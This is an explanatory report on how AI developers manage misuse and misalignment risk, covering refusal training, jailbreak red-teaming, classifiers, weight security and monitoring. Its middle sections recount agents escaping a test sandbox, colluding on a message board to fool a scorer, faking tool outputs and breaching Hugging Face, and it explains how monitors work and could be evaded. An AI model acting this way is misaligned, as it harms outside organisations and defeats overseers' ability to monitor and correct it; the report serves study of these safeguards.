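Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists a separate cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, dated 5 November.

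Staged access protects less when a competitor sells a similar model to everyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT while Anthropic still limited Mythos to a small group. A criminal who couldn't get Mythos could try to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards instead.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training adds almost nothing to the cost of answering each request because it doesn't need a second system, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests too. It probably stops most people who ask for something dangerous and would give up if the model refused.

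Refusal training is much weaker against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. With refusal training alone, the model blocked only 14% of them. The researchers had selected prompts that worked on a model without such training, so the figure is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary harmful requests.

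In a separate comparison using a sample of requests from human testers, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. A classifier on the requests cut the rate to 2%, and a second classifier on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the original harmful questions.

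### Classifiers on requests and answers

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller language models. The Anthropic researchers trained their classifiers using a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of both kinds of content, and the classifiers learned to tell them apart. One classifier checks the request before the model answers. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

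The developer can extend the list when a new danger appears, but a classifier trained on weapons may not catch fraud. Classifiers also use computing power and block some honest customers. The 2025 prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version blocked over 95% of the machine-generated jailbreaks and raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

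In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed by checking exchanges in two stages. The first is a detector that needs very little extra computation because it uses calculations the model has already made while answering. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together for more context. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the detector passed on about 5.5% of exchanges.

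The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk failure is a single attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk failures | Test queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of safeguards (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
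| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cheap detector, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the older system added about as much cost as the improved 2025 version, the newest one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals per 10 million queries, though some of those requests may be harmful.

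### Protecting the weights from theft

Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls this unauthorised access and distinguishes it from a customer's misuse of access the developer granted. It asks developers to consider who might want the weights and how skilled they are and, where relevant, to have security experts try to break in.

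Some of the recommended protections are particular to AI. Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves its network. In a hypothetical case where the weights took up a terabyte and the system allowed out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice. The institute also warns of extraction attacks, which can reveal information about a model to an attacker who has no copy of the weights.

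An employee with permission to handle the weights is harder to stop. The institute suggests giving fewer staff access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. These rules slow down research, and two employees working together could still defeat them. The institute also advises companies to sufficiently reduce the risk of theft before developing a model that would be unsafe if stolen. If a company learns that the risk has risen, it should adjust or halt development until the weights are secure again.

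A developer needs evidence about both its weight security and its classifiers. Securing the weights does not stop customers from misusing the model, and a thief can run stolen weights without the classifier, however accurate it is.

### How a red team tests safeguards

Practice 4.2 of the NIST draft describes how to test whether someone could bypass a model's safeguards to misuse it. The developer gives a red team a clear goal, such as getting useful answers to a fixed set of dangerous questions, and decides in advance how to measure success. If testers use a harmless substitute task, it should be at least as easy as the real misuse, because they could fail at a harder task even when the real misuse is possible.

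Team members need relevant skills, some independence from the developer and a reason to succeed. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should consider protecting them from legal action and account suspension. The institute also recommends considering several levels of access, from ordinary use to having the model's weights, and finding the lowest level at which the team succeeds.

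The developer then compares the team with the people in its threat profiles. A team of five with two weeks has far less time than a state agency with a year. To make up for this, the developer can give the team more access or information, or divide the task into smaller parts. The developer should add a margin of safety for any remaining gap, as in capability tests.

In a 2025 study, for example, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers, to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most or all questions in a subject. They estimate that 183 took an active part. The researchers set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a successful approach. Participants knew how the system was built, and after a first submission they learned which answers had passed.

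The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One seemed to succeed, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had signalled the system to stop. Because the classifier had worked, testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The design met much of Practice 4.2, but the average active participant spent only about 26 hours on the task, which is short for a determined attacker. In the later study, the only universal jailbreak against the single-classifier system took 100 hours to find. The prize was also small compared with what a criminal group might earn, and testers could collect it for answers with half the normal detail, so they had little reason to look for better ones.

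### Hours of expert effort

AISI measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. Of two leading models released six months apart, the older took 10 minutes and the newer over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's testing, compared 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

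AISI found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes stronger safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to misuse.

Cyber safeguards have also failed under expert attack. The Decoder reported that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how effective the final version was.

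These hours are also hard to convert into the time a criminal would need. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts. But an expert only has to find a method once, and many novices could use it if it became public.

### From test results to residual risk

In the fraud example, safeguards were assumed to keep 80% of the criminal groups from getting the model's help. A developer has to estimate that share from tests like these. It can compare the skill and time its testers needed to get past the safeguards with the skill and time of the people in each threat profile, then estimate how many of them would succeed.

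Suppose a model without safeguards would add $10 million of harm a year, spread evenly among its misusers, and 5% of them could find a jailbreak on their own. Safeguards would then leave a residual risk of $0.5 million a year. If one misuser publishes the method and everyone can use it until the developer fixes it, the year's total rises to about $0.9 million if the fix takes two weeks and about $2.9 million if it takes three months. The speed of the fix can therefore matter more than the number of skilled attackers. Practice 4.2 asks developers to consider when they would learn of a published weakness and how quickly they could fix it.

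An attack that gets past a safeguard can also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. But AISI's jailbreaks caused little loss in performance, so developers shouldn't count on attacks making the answers worse.

Safeguards may protect better against misuse that takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues modelled a dangerous process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is only 0.6%. This assumes that success on one step doesn't make success on the next more likely, but a universal jailbreak works on many steps. The attacker can also retry a failed step. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it would be unsafe to base a release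 decision on it.

If the residual risk is too high or too uncertain, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers add safeguards, spend more time estimating the risk, or release the model to fewer people. It also recommends that they consider a larger safety margin for more severe risks, because attackers keep learning after release.

### Why "no failure found" is weak evidence

A safeguard can withstand days of public testing and then fail. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past a protected model's safeguards on eight questions about chemical weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, so a report written on the fifth day would have found no failure. Over the next two days, four participants succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

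The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone misusing a model in real life might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses. But real attackers can keep trying for longer than a week.

The earlier study's result is consistent with a similar weakness. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one every 1,600 hours, assuming testers find them at a constant average rate. Forty people working full-time could put in 1,600 hours in a week. If the true rate had been one every 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration, the study would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none.

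Small numbers also limit the 2026 comparison. The newest system's failure rate was about a quarter of the older system's, but testers found only one failure in the newest system. If it were no better than the old one, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one failure in 198,000 queries. That estimate assumes the queries are independent, although testers learn from each attempt. The two tests also used different questions and payments. The cost savings are much better established than the gain in robustness.

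A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that other experts find. Participants found no universal jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The same caution applies to Fable 5. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours testing its models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI had found one in every system it had tested up to December 2025, so this result probably reflects real progress. But a universal jailbreak may still exist, and a well-funded group might be able to find one in a year.

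### Models with openly released weights

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Once the public can download the weights, identity checks no longer control who uses them, protection against theft is pointless, and users can switch off separate classifiers. Refusal training remains in the weights, but AISI found that users can remove it cheaply. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't control. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

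A test of the online version is therefore weak evidence of the risk of releasing the weights. For this case, Practice 4.2 calls for developers to consider attackers with direct access to the model's code and weights. If safeguards are easy to remove, the residual risk will be close to that of the model without them.

The most promising safeguard for open models is to remove selected material, such as certain biological sequences, from the training data so that the model doesn't learn dangerous knowledge. In 2025, AISI described early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning a harmful ability while preserving useful ones, but it remained unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. Filtering may help less in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

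The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests training that makes safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, and "unlearning", which tries to reduce a finished model's knowledge of harmful information. A developer needs to test both methods on the weights it plans to publish, with a red team that can retrain them.

The developer can also offer the model online before publishing its weights. This gives the developer evidence of real misuse while it can still withdraw the model or keep the weights private. After publication, it can ask hosting platforms to act against versions altered to make misuse easier.

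Other protections work outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers use them. These measures work against users of any model, including a stolen one. According to AISI's report, open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. Strong safeguards on closed models can therefore give defenders some time to prepare, but they can't stop others from eventually building and publishing a model with the same abilities.

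## Managing risk during training and internal use

A model can now do harm before it is released. During training, it may run programs, install software and work on one task for hours. Once staff start using it, it may change the company's code and read its messages. A company that first checks a model just before release assumes that the model can do no harm until customers have it, which was reasonable when models only produced text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

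Some models never reach a pre-release check because the developer builds them for research and doesn't plan to sell them. Capability tests also carry risk. A hacking test, for example, runs a model with its refusals and filters switched off before anyone knows how capable it is.

Pre-release tests can also miss behaviour that appears only during long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that this model's mathematical work had led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, and that the persistence that made it useful also gave it more chances to do things users didn't want. OpenAI wrote new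 tests based on the failures, then restored limited access under closer monitoring. It concluded that it could not anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests. Supervised internal use is therefore partly a test, but it exposes the company's systems to the model before all the relevant tests exist.

### What the frameworks ask at these stages

To manage risk before release, the Seoul commitments and the EU code rely mainly on risk assessments, tests during development and protection of the weights. These measures help only indirectly when a model breaks out of the company's own test environment, and a capability test may itself give the model the chance to do so.

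The White House accord addresses the problem better because it includes promises to monitor models during training and keep them from entering other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, asks governments to go further and require developers to secure the systems they control.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events back to April. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did in the week of the attack.

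The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without a direct internet connection. The agents could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The two models involved were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage.

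| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Others find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in the hacking test gain administrator control of the service. |
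| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test. On-call responders advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI discovers the break-in, rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
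| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents. OpenAI links them to the attack and starts to contain them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

When Hugging Face made its announcement, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the day after the announcement, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

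METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the days up to 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also misused accounts and systems belonging to other organisations. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

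The test contributed to the attack. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they kept looking for another way to pass. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions online, but METR, which read the board and about 1,300 records of individual runs, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

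Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the answers. They did not submit them because they assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, partly to learn about this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers would have passed.

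METR also found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. These agents were already looking for ways to cheat, so the figure doesn't reflect how the models generally behave. But it shows how little their training restrained them once other agents were doing the same thing.

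### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had treated a model without direct internet access as contained, but such a model can still reach the internet if it can take over another system that has a connection. Agents could also leave messages in the shared service, which undermined the separation between them, so two protections that looked independent both relied on the same piece of software.

Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had relied on a forecast of the model's capabilities to decide whether to monitor it, so the error in the forecast also weakened the company's protection against such errors.

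Training had rewarded some of the behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and received full credit. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs behind the research model. If the company had tracked how often they occurred during training, it would have had a warning before the hacking test began. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

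Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also missed several other warnings and failed to act on others. More detection tools would not have corrected two of these failures. On 27 June, staff correctly traced a security alert to the test but let the test continue. After the break-in of early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board.

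OpenAI has since removed the shared service from the environment where agents run. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with two separate layers of network restrictions. It has also extended its monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

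METR and Redwood did not assess these repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at the period around the attack. The account of what happened in May and June, and of what the company fixed, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

OpenAI also argues that the models customers use are much safer. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. These results are reassuring about the products but less relevant to research, where OpenAI often runs models without those protections.

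### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

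Misconfiguration is a more ordinary cause than hundreds of agents working together, and it is probably easier to fix. It is also harder to rule out, because a company may run many tests and a mistake in any one of them can be enough. These incidents make it difficult to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as the product of one unusual model.

### Three stages and four layers

On 18 November, OpenAI published a fuller account of how it manages risk before and after release. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and uses four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block an action or request, and monitoring. It relies on different layers as a model gains access to more systems.

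| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes with limited permissions and no live internet | Containment, backed by monitoring that can stop the work |
| Internal deployment | Potentially the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its infrastructure | Alignment, blocking safeguards and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Protections against both misuse and misalignment, at much larger scale |

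During research, the sandbox has to be the main safeguard, because training is still shaping the model's behaviour and some tests require its filters to be off. Staff who use a model for programming can't keep it in the same sandbox, because it needs access to the company's code. OpenAI then depends much more on the model staying within its instructions. Moving a model from research to internal use is therefore a release decision of its own, and a developer needs good evidence of alignment before making it.

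OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, describes some of that evidence. The company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. It also compares test results with real use, and found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what one might fear. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The tests can therefore help to rank models, but they are a poor guide to how often a given model will misbehave.

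In case the sandbox fails, OpenAI has made it easier to stop a model. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, announced on 9 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Control Room can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

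The 35 seconds start when someone gives the command. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI did not begin to contain them until July 20. A faster off-switch would have done little to shorten those 12 days, because the company hadn't noticed the problem.

### How the monitoring works

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) sets out a system that starts with checks that use few resources and adds more intensive ones where they seem necessary. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the steps. Simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal calculations. They pass on whatever they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest in case they missed something. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds a problem, an investigating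 agent goes through the wider record, runs code in isolation if necessary, and works out what happened; serious cases go to a person.

OpenAI skips the first step for frontier training runs and staff use of Codex, its programming tool, and sends them straight to the second model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a great deal in one long turn, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

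Much of this depends on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In July, the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which would have made them easy to catch. That openness may not last, because if a developer penalised suspicious reasoning in training, a model could learn to write innocent reasoning and still misbehave. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, which should help keep it informative.

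The record of a model's actions can also be wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked a tool's output or the command they had run, all in what looked like small trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records. METR believes the preparations for the faking remained visible, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. A monitor is safer if it takes its evidence from systems that the agents can't reach.

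### A replay and a live alarm

OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring on recordings of the July incident. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. With that much notice, staff could very probably have prevented the breach.

The result depends partly on the starting point used. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. An alert 30 minutes after the agents reached the website would have come more than three days before the breach. The published figures fit better with a start on 9 July, when agents first broke out of their sandboxes. If that was the starting point, the replay may reveal little about how quickly the system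 would have caught the earlier internet access.

A replay is also an easier test than a new incident. OpenAI designed the monitoring after studying this attack, and acknowledges in its technical report that hindsight improved its ability to find such behaviour. The company also chose the recording, ran the test and published the result. A future model might try to evade this monitor, which the agents on the recording weren't trying to do.

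A replay also can't show how people would respond to the alert. Staff received one on 27 June and let the test run. False alarms make such mistakes more likely. If a company ran 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face 100 false alarms a day. Replaying a single real attack wouldn't show this.

The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew it was coming. On the 20th, a research model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, the alert that led to the discovery of the agents came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

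The sandbox had failed again, only weeks after OpenAI began strengthening its research environments, but this time another layer worked. That supports using several layers, but it is only one case. With 95% confidence, a single success rules out only a monitor that catches fewer than 5% of escapes. The public is also more likely to hear about escapes that a monitor catches than about those it misses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleged 80 loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI in a lawsuit filed in November. If that number is even roughly right, two well-documented incidents are a small sample.

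OpenAI says it also uses simulated attacks, audits of its internal traffic and red-teaming to check the system. A stronger test would have outsiders design attacks that the monitoring team hasn't seen, then count misses and false alarms. METR is due to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that assessment could provide some of this evidence.

### What the controls cost

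After the July incident and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

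Anthropic also stopped some work, reporting in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies therefore delayed work on unreleased models, which a check just before release would not have required.

Monitoring adds a continuing compute overhead, which Constantin put at about 20% in August. OpenAI had made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and had applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. If the 20% is added to the compute the run already needs, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve on the same hardware. The August version checked every token with detectors inside the model, a step that frontier training runs now skip, so the current figure may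 be different.

Better engineering could reduce the overhead, as it did for Anthropic's misuse classifiers. The reduction may be smaller, though, because those classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content, while a monitor used during training has to detect almost any unauthorised action.

Over a year of continuous training, a 20% monitoring overhead would use as much computing power as 73 days of unmonitored training, nearly three times the length of OpenAI's two pauses combined. A company under pressure to save money would save more by reducing monitoring than by avoiding another pause, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

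## Monitoring and responding to misuse after release

After releasing a model, a developer can compare actual use with its earlier estimates of who might misuse the model and how often the safeguards would fail. Monitoring this use is similar to monitoring models in training, except that outside users now write the prompts, and nearly all of them have harmless purposes.

### What the frameworks ask

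The Hiroshima Process code says the least about monitoring and responding to misuse after release. Action 2 asks developers in general terms to watch for misuse and fix weaknesses. The code also asks that a wide range of people be able to report problems. Action 4 asks developers to share what they learn, including information on attempts to bypass safeguards, with governments, other companies, researchers and civil society.

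In Objective 6 of its NIST draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers monitor every channel through which people access the model, decide in advance who will respond to incidents, and rehearse responses to the most urgent cases if the risk justifies it. It also recommends that they give outsiders and staff ways to report problems, promise not to punish good-faith researchers, and pay for useful findings. Developers are also advised to test their systems for detecting misuse periodically, including with red teams.

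Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, signatories gather information after release mainly to learn whether the risk they accepted is still acceptable, but also to better forecast when a future model will reach the next risk tier. A developer could therefore close thousands of malicious accounts and still fall short of the code if nobody passed the findings to the people who wrote the risk assessment.

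### Where the signals come from

The classifiers that block dangerous answers can also record who asked for them. One blocked question about a toxin is weak evidence of misuse, but forty rephrasings of it in an evening suggest that someone is looking for a jailbreak. Account behaviour provides other clues, such as requests arriving faster than a person can type, or dozens of new accounts paying with the same card.

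Some evidence of misuse never passes through the developer's servers. The European Commission lists software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media as places to look for patterns of use. For serious incidents, it adds police reports, press reports and incident databases. For example, a fraud victim may have the messages that a criminal wrote with a model, while the developer has only a polite business letter containing nothing its classifier would flag.

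The U.S. institute suggests monitoring traffic with tiered checks like those OpenAI uses on models in training, starting with automated scans that use few resources. It expects this to save effort, widen coverage and protect privacy, since staff open fewer conversations.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold 10 million conversations with a model each day, 100 of them malicious. The detector catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second, independent review then keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

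| Stage (invented example) | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second review | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If each case took a person 20 minutes, checking everything the detector flagged would take about 420 full-time staff, while checking only the cases still flagged after the second review would take eight. A company that automatically banned every user in the last row would still punish more innocent people than guilty ones.

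Raising the detector's catch rate from 95% to 99% of malicious conversations barely changes the share of flags that are correct, which stays just under 1%. Reducing the proportion of harmless conversations it wrongly flags from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the share of correct flags to almost 9%, before any second review.

The 47% figure holds only if the two stages make different mistakes, and often they won't. A professional security tester asks for the same things as a criminal, so a second AI model that reads only the conversation may make the same mistake as the first. Suppose the second review keeps 500 of the 10,000 false flags for this reason, plus 1% of the rest. About 595 harmless conversations then remain flagged, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 47% to 13%. A reviewer with different information, such as the customer's identity or a contract for the test, would help more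 than another model reading the same text.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to find what the detector missed. The second review covers only flagged conversations, so it can't catch the five malicious conversations that the detector misses each day. The company could check a random 5% of unflagged traffic, but that sample would contain only one malicious conversation every four days on average. In those four days, a reviewer that wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary conversations would raise about 2,000 false alarms. If the reviewer also missed the same kinds of misuse as the detector, it would not find the malicious conversation, and the company might wrongly conclude that there was none.

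Grouping conversations by account works much better than judging each one alone. Suppose each account holds 20 conversations a day and all 100 malicious conversations come from five accounts. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find all five, and chance alone will add an innocent account only about once every two days. In practice, more innocent accounts would be investigated, because someone like a security tester asks similar questions all day and can be falsely flagged repeatedly, but grouping would still be far better.

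### After a person confirms the misuse

The developer can then refuse particular requests, restrict the account or close it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests limits on organisations as well as on individual users. For extreme risks, its suggestions include returning to an earlier version of the model or withdrawing the model from service.

Closing an account stops its owner only until they open another, and it alerts them that they have been detected. Investigators may therefore want to watch the account for a few days to find connected accounts, though this lets some harm continue. None of the three frameworks includes guidance on how to choose between closing an account immediately and watching it first, but a company could specify in its incident plan how much harm it will tolerate while it watches.

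The developer next has to repair the safeguard that failed. If the user had a jailbreak, others may have it too, so the developer should search past traffic for the same technique and block it in future. Under Practice 7.3, the developer also defines which events it will report, puts verified cases into a standard format, and shares them with incident databases and other model developers. If one company has linked an email address or payment card to a criminal, another company may be able to use it to find the same person in minutes. Developers need to be more careful about sharing details of the technique, because they may teach others to copy it.

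Finally, developers should use the findings to update the original assessment. Under the EU code, grounds for updating a model report include serious incidents, near misses, new tools, a change in how customers use the model, and evidence that an earlier evaluation was misleading. An incident involving a similar model can be enough. If a developer plans to change the model in a way that requires an updated report, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

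The developer can use monitoring results to correct its threat profile only if it knows roughly how much misuse it fails to detect. In the payment-fraud example, the developer expected 40 criminal groups to get past its safeguards. If it finds 12 after release, its estimate may have been too high, or the estimate may have been right and its monitoring detected only 30% of the groups.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

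Companies publish some of what they find in threat reports. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that the people behind them were mostly using AI to speed up old methods, and that they were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

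Anthropic reported the most disputed case on 13 November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

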